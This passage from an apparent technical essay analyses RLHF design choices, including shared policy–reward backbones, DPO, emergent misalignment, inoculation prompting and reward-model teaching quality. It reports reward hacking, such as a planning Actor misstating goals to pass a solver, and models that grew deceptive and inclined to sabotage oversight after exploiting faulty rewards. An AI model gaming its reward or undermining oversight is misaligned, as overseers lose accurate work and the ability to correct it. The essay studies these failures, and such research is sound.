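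Their method, Hydra-RLHF, replaces the four networks with one. They first trained a backbone with two output layers, one to predict words and one to score answers. The training loss was

word-prediction loss on the preferred answer + 0.1 × reward model's comparison loss

They then froze this network and gave the policy and the critic separate sets of LoRA weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes a network's behaviour by training small matrices added to its frozen layers. With the added matrices switched off, the frozen network serves as both the starting model and the reward model.

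Joint training shapes the policy's starting features to suit the reward task as well as word prediction. This gives the policy and reward model more in common than if they had only started from the same pretrained model, and it makes the features used to compute the reward scores available to the policy. During reinforcement learning, though, the policy's LoRA weights can change how it uses those features, and the reward model's loss no longer has any effect.

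The table compares Hydra-RLHF with ordinary separate models for Llama 7B, on four sets of comparisons. Reward accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with held-out preferences. The win rate is how often the policy is expected to beat the other methods that Santacroce and colleagues tested, with GPT-4 grading the answers.

| Data | Reward accuracy: separate | Reward accuracy: joint | Policy win rate: separate | Policy win rate: joint |
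|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, ranked by GPT-4 | 93.5% | 95.4% | 48.8% | 54.1% |
| Open-source assistant data | 76.8% | 85.5% | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 69.3% | 69.4% | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| StackExchange questions | 63.9% | 64.2% | 49.4% | 55.4% |

Santacroce and colleagues suggest that joint training produced a better reward model, which in turn trained a better policy. Their results on the individual datasets give this little support. Reward accuracy rose most on the assistant data, where the policy gained least, and barely changed on the summaries and StackExchange questions, where the policy gained most. With a smaller model, OPT 1.3B, the separately trained policy averaged 56.6 per cent, compared with 52.3 per cent for the jointly trained one. The researchers suspect that the smaller network lacked the capacity for both tasks.

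The joint backbone also did not bring the reward model's ratings into line with GPT-4's. On StackExchange questions, the jointly trained reward model scored the policy's answers above the starting model's in 89 per cent of cases, but GPT-4 rated them about equal, at 45.6 per cent to 45.2. The mismatch was similar with separate models, where the reward model scored the policy's answers higher in 90 per cent of cases and GPT-4 rated them slightly worse. On the summaries, the joint reward model scored the starting model higher, while GPT-4 rated the policy higher. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, but these results give no sign that a common backbone prevents a policy from gaining reward without getting better.

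### A theorem about shared backbones

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* that a shared trunk limits reward hacking. Their model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, translates a planning problem, such as how to rearrange some blocks, from English into a formal language called PDDL. A program called a solver then looks for a plan. The solver receives only the formal version, so the model can cheat by leaving out part of the goal, which makes the problem easier.

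One network plays three roles. The Actor writes the formal version, the Judge predicts whether the solver will find a plan, and the Editor repairs failed versions. About 95 per cent of the weights are common to all three, and each role has a small private part. The Actor's reward is

R = b + 0.3s

where b is 1 if the solver succeeds and 0 if it fails, and s is the Judge's score, between 0 and 1.

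The theorem concerns small changes to the weights. Let J be the Actor's average reward and C the rate at which its formal versions are actually correct. For some positive constant a, Zhang and colleagues define a hacking gradient

g = ∇J − a∇C

and measure the hacking gain of a small change Δθ as g · Δθ. This is the part of the rise in reward that a rise in correctness does not explain. Among all changes of length 1, the one that points along g has the largest gain, and that gain equals the length of g.

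They then treat g as a random vector with the same variance σ² in every direction. If the Actor is a separate model with P weights, g has P components and a length of about σ√P, which is also the Actor's largest hacking gain. For the shared backbone, they count only changes that leave the Judge and the Editor undisturbed, and they assume that any change to the common weights would disturb one or the other. That leaves only the Actor's private part. If it has h weights, the largest gain is at most σ√h. The private part holds about 1.67 per cent of the weights, and √0.0167 is about 0.13, so under the theorem, sharing the backbone reduces the largest gain to roughly an eighth of what a separate Actor could achieve.

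The theorem provides no guarantee in ordinary RLHF, where the two models start from the same pretrained model but share nothing else. The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so its losses don't constrain the policy's weights. This also applies to Hydra-RLHF once reinforcement learning begins.

A true shared trunk could meet the conditions in principle, but there are far too few human labels. Each comparison contributes one gradient, so the 60,000 labels collected by Ziegler and colleagues could constrain at most 60,000 independent directions in a network of 774 million weights. Zhang and colleagues show that if the other roles leave k directions of the backbone unconstrained, the bound becomes σ√(h + k). Here k is nearly 774 million, so the bound is almost exactly the same as for separate models.

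Their own system has much the same problem. Its main training run used about 12,000 solver interactions. Even if each supplied a thousand independent gradients, they would cover 12 million of about 7 billion directions. The assumption is formally about the average over all possible examples, and it may hold there, but a training run constrains the network only through the examples it uses.

The theorem also counts only changes that leave the Judge undisturbed, but training merely penalizes changes that disturb it, so a large enough gain for the Actor can outweigh the penalty. Because the two share weights, an Actor update may even raise the Judge's scores for bad answers. In the planning system, new results from the solver then correct the Judge, but a reward model trained on a fixed set of human comparisons gets no such correction.

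We also can't assume that the hacking gradient is equally strong in all directions. A policy usually exploits particular features, such as a confident tone, and it may not need to change the backbone to do so. In the earlier two-feature example, the policy learned to follow confidence instead of correctness by changing just two output weights, and the Actor's private part has over a hundred million weights.

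The experiments do not test the theorem either. On a planning task with disguised names, the full system solved 71 per cent of problems, while a version with three separate 7-billion-weight models solved none. Zhang and colleagues call this consistent with their analysis. But an Actor that was hacking its reward would often pass the solver while misstating the problem, and this one never passed the solver, which suggests that the separate models failed to learn. The figures for the system without a Judge are also hard to reconcile. A version with only an Actor and an Editor solved none of these problems, yet elsewhere the paper reports that the system without the Judge solved 13 per cent of them correctly.

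### One model in both roles

The planning system uses nearly the same model for both roles. The Judge and the Actor differ mainly in a learned role marker and a small output layer, so any concept the Judge relies on is also available to the Actor throughout training. The results apply to the case where the solver anchors the rewards.

| Training | Solver finds a plan | Plan found and problem stated correctly | Share of solved problems misstated |
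|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's rewards only | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Without the Judge | 44.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| Full system | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Adding the Judge greatly reduced cheating, even though Zhang and colleagues trained it only to predict the solver's verdict. Its scores averaged 0.76 for solvable, correct versions, 0.48 for solvable versions that misstated the problem, and 0.19 for versions the solver rejected. A perfect predictor of the solver would have scored both solvable groups at 1. So the Judge was useful because it departed from its training target by scoring misstated versions lower than correct ones, which was closer to the real goal.

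One explanation is that faithful translations were easier for the network to recognize than solvable ones, and it used faithfulness as a proxy for solvability. This would be goal misgeneralization that happened to help. Another is that misstated problems tend to contain the kinds of irregularity that often make the solver fail, so the Judge was less sure about them. Either way, the Actor's solutions became much more faithful, which is some evidence that the Actor used the concept, but not that sharing weights was the reason. A separate Judge that made the same fortunate errors could have given the same scores. The run with separate models can't show whether sharing weights mattered, because those models never learned the task.

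Developers can also drop the solver and use the policy's own judgements as the whole reward, which removes the only outside correction. The policy in the two-feature example had learned to favour confidence over correctness. If it became its own judge, it would give a confident wrong answer +8 and a hesitant correct one −8, and further training would strengthen the mistake. A model can improve by this method if it judges better than it answers, but sharing all the weights between policy and judge does not ensure that.

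### No separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on human comparisons without building a reward model first. It starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π0(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the policy's implicit reward. It measures how much more likely the policy is than its starting model to give the answer. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt:

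P(A beats B) = σ(β log(π(A|x) / π0(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x) / π0(B|x)))

Every quantity on the right comes from the policy or its starting model. DPO adjusts the policy's weights to make the observed human choices as probable as possible under this formula, just as reward-model training adjusts the reward model's weights.

In the earlier example of the disputed drug, a 3-point reward lead for admitting ignorance, with β = 1, raised the share of answers admitting ignorance from 10 to 69 per cent and cut the share naming a dose from 90 to 31 per cent. The implicit rewards are log(0.69/0.10) = 1.93 for admitting ignorance and log(0.31/0.90) = −1.07 for naming a dose. They differ by 3, so the reward lead can be recovered from the change in the policy's probabilities.

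In DPO, the same weights determine both the implicit reward and the answers, so the implicit reward can't rely on a concept that is unavailable to the policy. The implicit reward and the policy can still favour different answers, because the implicit reward measures a change from the starting model. If the implicit reward favoured admitting ignorance by 1 point instead of 3, the policy would admit ignorance only 23 per cent of the time and otherwise name a dose.

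DPO also does not fix underspecified data. If the policy learns to give confident answers instead of correct ones, its implicit reward will favour confident answers too, and there is no separate reward model that could score the answer about the disputed drug correctly.

Swamy and colleagues (2025) established conditions under which a separate reward model adds nothing. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy are equally expressive, meaning that every scoring rule the reward model can learn is the implicit reward of some policy that training can reach, and vice versa. Fitting a reward model then finds the rule that best explains the comparisons, and perfect reinforcement learning turns that rule into the matching policy. DPO looks for the best fit among the same rules, so it reaches the same policy. The answers the policy writes during reinforcement learning make no difference,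 because they add no new human judgements.

Under these conditions, a reward model passes on everything it learned from the comparisons. Real training departs from them in at least two ways. First, Ziegler and colleagues calculated the best possible policy for their sentiment task and found that their trained policy fell well short of it after 2 million continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap. Second, Santacroce and colleagues note that reward modelling assumes that judging an answer is easier than writing one. When that holds, a reward model can learn a simple rule from few comparisons, such as whether a proof's steps follow from one another, while a policy trained directly on the same comparisons may learn a cruder one.

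## Why a shared start might lead both models to the same concept

A policy that starts from the same weights as its reward model can still learn a cruder rule from the scores. Some researchers nevertheless expect the two to agree, because of what pretraining has already taught them both. Stated in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretraining gives both the reward model and the policy the intended concept.
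2. Fine-tuning builds on strong features that a network already has, in preference to forming new ones.
3. The feature that best explains the reward model's training labels also best explains the rewards the policy receives.
4. So both models settle on that feature.

Training selects the concept separately in each model, from features the model had from the start, and the reward model never transfers the concept to the policy. If the argument holds, a policy trained with an unrelated reward model could also learn the right concept, provided the policy's own pretraining had supplied it.

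### Whether pretraining supplies the concept

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gave an early version of the argument. Networks trained only to predict their data often develop a simple internal feature, sometimes a single neuron, for something like a tree. Wentworth explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information about a thing that matters far away from it and drops the rest, such as the pattern of the bark. A predictor with limited capacity needs such summaries, so many different networks should find the same ones. Wentworth estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values.

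Wentworth then supposes that a second learner, trained on human feedback, can use those features. Feedback is always an imperfect proxy for what people want, but if it is noisy, it may fit what people want about as well as it fits the flawed process that produced it. In the medicines case, noisy ratings might be equally consistent with "correct" and with "what a hurried rater would tick". If the network already has a feature for the first and would have to build one for the second, it may well use the first. The feedback has to be accurate enough to point to the right concept and noisy enough to hide the raters' quirks, and Wentworth concedes that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions. He gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance, and the whole path about 10 per cent, so he thought a network much more likely to have the concept than to learn to pursue it.

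Commenters on the essay raised several objections. Evan Hubinger replied that a good natural abstraction makes a rough proxy less likely, but that a network can represent the concept accurately in its model of the world and still pursue something else. Wei Dai asked whether pretraining would supply the philosophical reasoning needed to work out what someone's values imply. Another commenter noted that people can have a clear idea of something impossible, such as a voting system that meets all the conditions in Arrow's theorem. Wentworth was much more confident that the things people value are natural abstractions than that values themselves are. The premise is safer to assume for simpler goals, such as positive sentiment in the GPT-2 experiments.

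*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks in general are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data, for different objectives, or on images instead of text. If that is right, a reward model and a policy might not need a shared backbone to have much the same concepts.

Later work supports a narrower version of the claim. One common test finds an input's nearest neighbours in each network's internal space and counts how many the two networks share. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that this local agreement has held up under re-examination. But *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

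Neighbourhoods carry relevant information because they depend on how strongly a network represents each feature. In the earlier two-feature example, where confidence was the stronger feature, a correct, confident answer lies closer to a wrong, confident one than to a correct, hesitant one. If correctness were the stronger feature, it would lie closer to the correct, hesitant one. However, much of the evidence for convergence compares images or video with text, where subject matter probably determines most of the neighbours. Two networks could agree closely on which texts are about aspirin and still differ on whether they represent correctness or confidence more strongly.

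### Whether fine-tuning reuses broad concepts

Evidence that a shared start might lead both models to the same concept comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They gave misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions and in 6 per cent on a set of 48 preregistered questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce it.

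A model that wrote insecure code and otherwise behaved normally would have fitted the training data just as well. One proposed explanation for why models learn the broader behaviour instead is that it is easier to learn. For example, suppose a network can learn to give bad medical advice through a general feature, "the speaker is harmful", with strength 1, or through a narrow one, "the speaker is harmful about medicine", with strength 0.5. As in the two-feature example, a feature's influence grows with the square of its strength, so the general feature has four times the influence of the narrow one and supplies 80 per cent of the learned tendency. That part also affects answers about money or cars, and no training example corrects it because the data contain only medical questions.

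In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. This suggests that ordinary training rarely finds a narrow solution, though it does not prove that none exists.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the general feature inside GPT-4o. They first reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. They then used some of GPT-4o's pretraining data to fit a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. From 2.1 million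 features, they picked out ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. Strengthening one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. So the feature was available before anyone trained GPT-4o on bad advice.

Nadaf tested whether a model needs such a feature to learn the broad behaviour. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once with the speaker described as careful. The differences in its internal activity gave a small set of directions that was largely the same across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to the model without fine-tuning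 it produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers.

This is good evidence that the broad behaviour uses existing structure. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment does not show that a model without the general concept would learn the narrow one instead. Nadaf also took the directions from an instruction-tuned model, so they may not have formed during pretraining.

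Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that a general concept of harmfulness is involved. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data in the original model's internal space. The nearer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Distance predicts the answer to any single prompt less well than this figure suggests, because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the result for the best layer.

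They also rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, which reduced the misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. In one OLMo model, the internal directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those produced by bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that such misalignment is sensitive to superficial properties of the data. Misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples, but most of that effect disappeared once the experimenters equalized response lengths.

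These findings weaken the case for a single "evil persona", but they support the premise that fine-tuning builds on existing features. The original model's representation predicted how far the lesson would spread, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could make similar predictions even from the pretrained model's activity, before instruction tuning. It is less certain that the lesson spreads according to a concept that a person would recognize.

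The premise also describes a preference, and strong enough training can override it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that, in a small artificial setting, rewards that are detailed and accurate enough can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces.

### Whether labels and rewards favour the same feature

This is the weakest premise, because the reward model and the policy learn different tasks from different data.

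Even if the two models have identical features and the scores are accurate, the feature that explains most of the variation can differ between their datasets. In the two-feature example, correctness moved the reward model's score by 4 points up or down, and confidence moved it by 3. Suppose that half the answers people compared were correct and half were confident, independently of each other. Correctness then contributes 16 to the variance of the scores and confidence contributes 9, so correctness explains 64 per cent of the variance. Suppose also that the policy already answers correctly 95 per cent of the time but sounds confident only half the time. In its answers, the contribution of correctness falls to 16 × 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 3.04, while the contribution of confidence stays at 9. Confidence now explains 75 per cent of the variance, so most of what the policy learns from its scores is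 about tone.

The two tasks also require features at different points in the answer. A reward model reads the whole answer before scoring it, so it can detect that the dose in the last line contradicts the one in the first. A policy has to choose its first word before any contradiction exists, so it needs a feature that is available then, such as what kind of answer it is about to write or what kind of speaker would write it. The backbone may well represent both features, but a shared start does not guarantee that training will strengthen the same one in both models.

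In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, policies learned something much broader than their judge was instructed to score. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning on health, legal, car-maintenance and coding questions. The judge was a language model prompted to reward inaccurate answers, and it scored only accuracy on the subject at hand. Many of the resulting policies still became misaligned on unrelated questions, and some mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single-number reward could have such a broad effect because it was "perhaps tapping into a representation already present in the model".

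The researchers ran the same training on a version of o3-mini that had not been trained to be safe, and it became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. Supervised fine-tuning had shown no such difference between versions of GPT-4o with and without safety training. They suspect that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because it generates the answers that training then reinforces.

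The effect isn't universal, though. Models that exploited faulty rewards while training on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

### Changing the prompt and keeping the answers

If the policy's own features determine how it generalises from training, changing how it represents the training examples should change what it learns, even when the answers stay the same. Developers do this with inoculation prompting, in which they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and remove it after training. For the medicines policy, they might add "answer with more confidence than the evidence allows" to the training prompts and keep the same overconfident answers. Once the instruction is removed, the trained model should be less overconfident than one trained on the plain questions.

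Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, report that this works. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training* found that only instructions whose meaning matched the behaviour were effective. The proposed explanation is that the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, so training has less to change. For a choice between two options, the push towards the trained option is proportional to 1 − p, where p is that option's current probability. If an instruction raises the probability of an overconfident answer from 0.05 to 0.9, then 1 − p falls from 0.95 to 0.1. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time* supports this explanation, because instructions that elicited more of the behaviour before training left less of it afterwards.

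Betley and colleagues found a similar effect with their insecure code. When the user's request presented the code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. But Nadaf did not reproduce this difference in the smaller Qwen model's answers. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on the insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time after training on the version with the educational request.

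More recent work suggests that prompts can still bring out the behaviour after inoculation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a related method that uses a special token to mark bad advice as belonging to a quarantined environment. After training on bad advice, the model became more misaligned when given prompts that merely resembled the training prompt, such as one mentioning "quarantine mode". These prompts had made no difference before that training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best brought back a suppressed behaviour put the model in an internal state like the one it had during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the behaviour better than similarity of wording, although the result is a correlation and comes only from Qwen2.5 models.

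The same answers can therefore teach a policy different things, depending on the prompt that comes with them. The original experiments on eliciting traits used only supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show that the method works as well when the policy learns from a reward model's scores.

### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a policy's improvement comes from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, replacing the usual reward for correct answers with increasingly poor substitutes. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500.

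| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The poorer rewards mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models, whose scores stayed flat or fell. Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to a habit Qwen2.5-Math-7B had before they trained it. In 65 per cent of its answers, it wrote Python code and predicted the output without being able to run it. These answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, well above its accuracy without code. After training with coin-toss rewards, it wrote code in 95.6 per cent of answers. Simply making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, while the same opening lowered the score of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6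 points.

Rewards assigned by coin toss cannot favour code on average, so something else must have strengthened the habit. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a word's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent in either direction, a word at probability 0.9 would reach the upper limit only at 1.08, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping therefore never limits the word's increases, though it does limit its decreases, at 0.72. An unlikely word can reach both limits. Random updates thus tend to make likely words more likely. When the researchers removed clipping, runs no longer improved consistently, though some still improved by chance.

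Other groups dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test in pretraining. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, the model could complete the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review also cites work that found that the clipping bias was too small to explain the improvement and that gains also occurred outside the Qwen family.

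Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards improved performance on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorized test questions cannot fully explain the gains. They also ran the cleanest test of the policy's role, using two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model. One was from the end of its main pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and the other was from 5 billion tokens into a second phase on more carefully chosen data. In 16 paired runs, both checkpoints learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards.

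Training on answers written by the earlier checkpoint improved that checkpoint by 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one by 4.5. With answers written by the later checkpoint, the average gains were 2.9 points for the earlier checkpoint and 13.7 for the later one. Individual runs varied enormously, and the best took the later checkpoint from 13.5 to 80 per cent using the earlier, weaker checkpoint's answers. The averages are more informative than that maximum, but both show that the same scores on the same answers can affect two closely related models very differently. A policy and reward model that were fine-tuned separately may differ at least as much.

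These policies could not inherit a concept from rewards set by a coin toss, yet what they learned still depended on their pretraining. A policy that learns the intended concept may also have got it from its own pretraining, whichever model supplied the rewards. To test whether a shared start adds anything, an experiment has to use the same initial policy each time and vary the pretrained model behind the rewards.

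## What changes when the reward model has a different base

Since a policy receives only scores, the reward model's base can matter only if it still affects those scores after training on human comparisons.

### What a reward model takes from its base

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten high-ranking reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Six were built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. Earlier work had found a difference between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored versions of "Freedom".

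To test whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad concerns. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", relate to individual achievement, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", relate to other people. When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. These differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

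The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages were about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart. The groups overlap a good deal: if the rankings followed bell curves, a random ranking from the higher group would be higher than a random ranking from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time. The Llama-based models also do not prefer agency outright. Their ten highest-scoring words included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

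The reversal matters because a reward model that merely favoured certain words would rank them highly whatever the question. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. For both questions, the Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, and the Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher. Those differences may come more from how familiar the words are than from values.

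The split between agency and communion existed before anyone trained a reward model. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the nouns, and found the same pattern in the instruction-tuned and pretrained-only versions. They also treated the difference between the two models' log-probabilities as an implicit reward, as DPO does, and gave more weight to words that at least one model was likely to use. Of the 85,517 tokens the models shared, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second from last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model.

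Public reward models differ in more than their base, so the researchers also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stayed the same. When they trained on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, more data helped, but they needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference.

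That figure doesn't apply to other bases. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the others remained after training on 100,000 comparisons. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000. Their developers used a method that preserves each base's ability to write text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

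The effect probably lasts because ordinary preference data contain few choices that depend on freedom or love, and the reward model keeps its base model's leanings where the comparisons leave a question open. In the GPT-2 experiments, 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach a reward model about cheerful prose, but those comparisons were about cheerfulness. Christian and colleagues also trained with LoRA, which changes a network less than full training can, so their runs may overstate how long the effect lasts.

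They expect these preferences to reach policies but did not train any. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives some idea of what could happen. Suppose a Llama policy is three times as likely to answer "Freedom" as "Love", and the penalty coefficient β is 1. A Llama-based reward model that scores "Freedom" 1 point higher would raise the ratio to about 8. A Gemma-based one that scores "Love" 1 point higher would lower it to about 1.1. When the policy and the reward model share a base, the same preference enters twice, through the starting policy and through the rewards.

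Real training might transmit much less than this, because policies picked up only a faint version of the quirk that Chen and colleagues planted in their reward models. However, judges from other model families have passed traits to policies. Christian and colleagues also cite Murthy and colleagues (2026), who followed language models through RLHF and found that differences due to the base were largest at the start and narrowed without disappearing, much as in the reward models.

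### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained policies as well as reward models in *RewardBench 2*. The paper mainly introduces a harder successor to the RewardBench leaderboard, with 1,865 prompts, most of which require a reward model to pick the one good answer out of four. To study what makes a reward model score well, they trained 120 of their own from several bases. Skills carried over from the base. On the mathematics questions, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 per cent, while one with the same training data and a Llama base ten times the size scored 69.9 per cent.

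Reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to pick better answers in best-of-16 selection, in which a model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one, without changing any weights. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87.

The other use was PPO, in which Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same initial policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The Allen Institute for AI built the Tulu 3 models on Meta's Llama 3.1, and the SFT version has had only supervised fine-tuning. The initial policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained further with DPO, on the preference data that Malik and colleagues used for many of their reward models, averaged 60.3.

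Nine reward models built on Tulu checkpoints raised the policy's score to between 59.5 and 60.7, although their own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had better benchmark scores, from 69.4 to 72.9, but raised the policy's score far less. The table includes only reward models trained with the same learning rate for one pass through their data. "Tulu" and "Skywork" are two sets of comparisons. Where a cell has two numbers, Malik and colleagues trained two such reward models.

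| Comparisons | Reward model's base | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu and Skywork | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu and Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9, 71.9 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Tulu only | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 60.0, 59.1 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Tulu only | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Skywork only | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

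When trained on the same comparisons, the Tulu-based reward models did 3 to 6 points better than the Llama-based ones in PPO and 1 to 3 points worse in best-of-16 selection. One of the Llama-based models barely changed the policy's score. A Tulu-based reward model that the researchers had deliberately damaged by training it on reversed preferences did as well in PPO as the best of the three Llama-based ones. The gap in PPO remained when the researchers reduced β from 0.05 to 0.0325.

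Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. But Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT were both fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, the first by Meta and the second by the Allen Institute. So the reward models that failed did so even though they had the same pretraining as the policy and presumably most of the same concepts.

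The reward model's starting point did not have to match the policy's exactly. Two of the successful reward models started from the last version of Tulu 3 8B, which had already been through DPO and reinforcement learning, and they raised the policy to 59.8 and 59.9. Success seems to depend on whether the reward model and the policy have some fine-tuning in common.

This experiment comes closer than any other in this literature to holding the policy fixed while changing the model behind the rewards, but it has two limitations. First, all the reward models used the policy's tokenizer, the scheme that divides text into tokens, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to program, and none of them was built on Qwen or Gemma. The experiment therefore can't show whether a different pretrained model would have done better or worse. Second, an average over nine tests measures how much the policy improved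 but not which goal it learned. A policy could improve very little and still have moved towards the intended goal.

### Why good judges made poor teachers

One possible explanation is that the Llama-based reward models ranked the policy's answers correctly but gave them nearly equal scores. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give a right or a wrong answer about a drug. One reward model scores the two answers 1 and −1, and another scores them 0.1 and −0.1. Both rank the answers correctly, so both would pick the right one in a best-of-2 selection, but the first pushes the policy ten times as hard at each step.

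Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out the general case. They define reward variance as the average squared distance of a score from the mean, over the answers that the policy itself would write:

Var = average over the policy's answers of (r(x, y) − mean score)²

In the example, the variance is 1 for the first reward model and 0.01 for the second. They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

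Var^(−1/3)

where Var is the average over the training prompts at the start of training. A variance 100 times smaller therefore raises this minimum by a factor of 100^(1/3), or about 4.6. The gradient is small when the variance is low, but that alone would not prove that training stays slow, because the gradient could grow quickly after a few steps. The harder part of the proof rules this out.

Multiplying the second reward model's scores by ten would solve the problem in this example, and Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling doesn't help when a reward model's scores vary mainly among answers that the policy rarely writes. Razin and colleagues construct a case with two good answers and two reward models that each give a high score to a different one. A policy that almost never writes the first answer learns very slowly from the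 first reward model, but learns quickly from the second if it sometimes writes the second answer. Another policy, equally good on average, learns quickly from the first and very slowly from the second, so which reward model is better for training depends on the policy.

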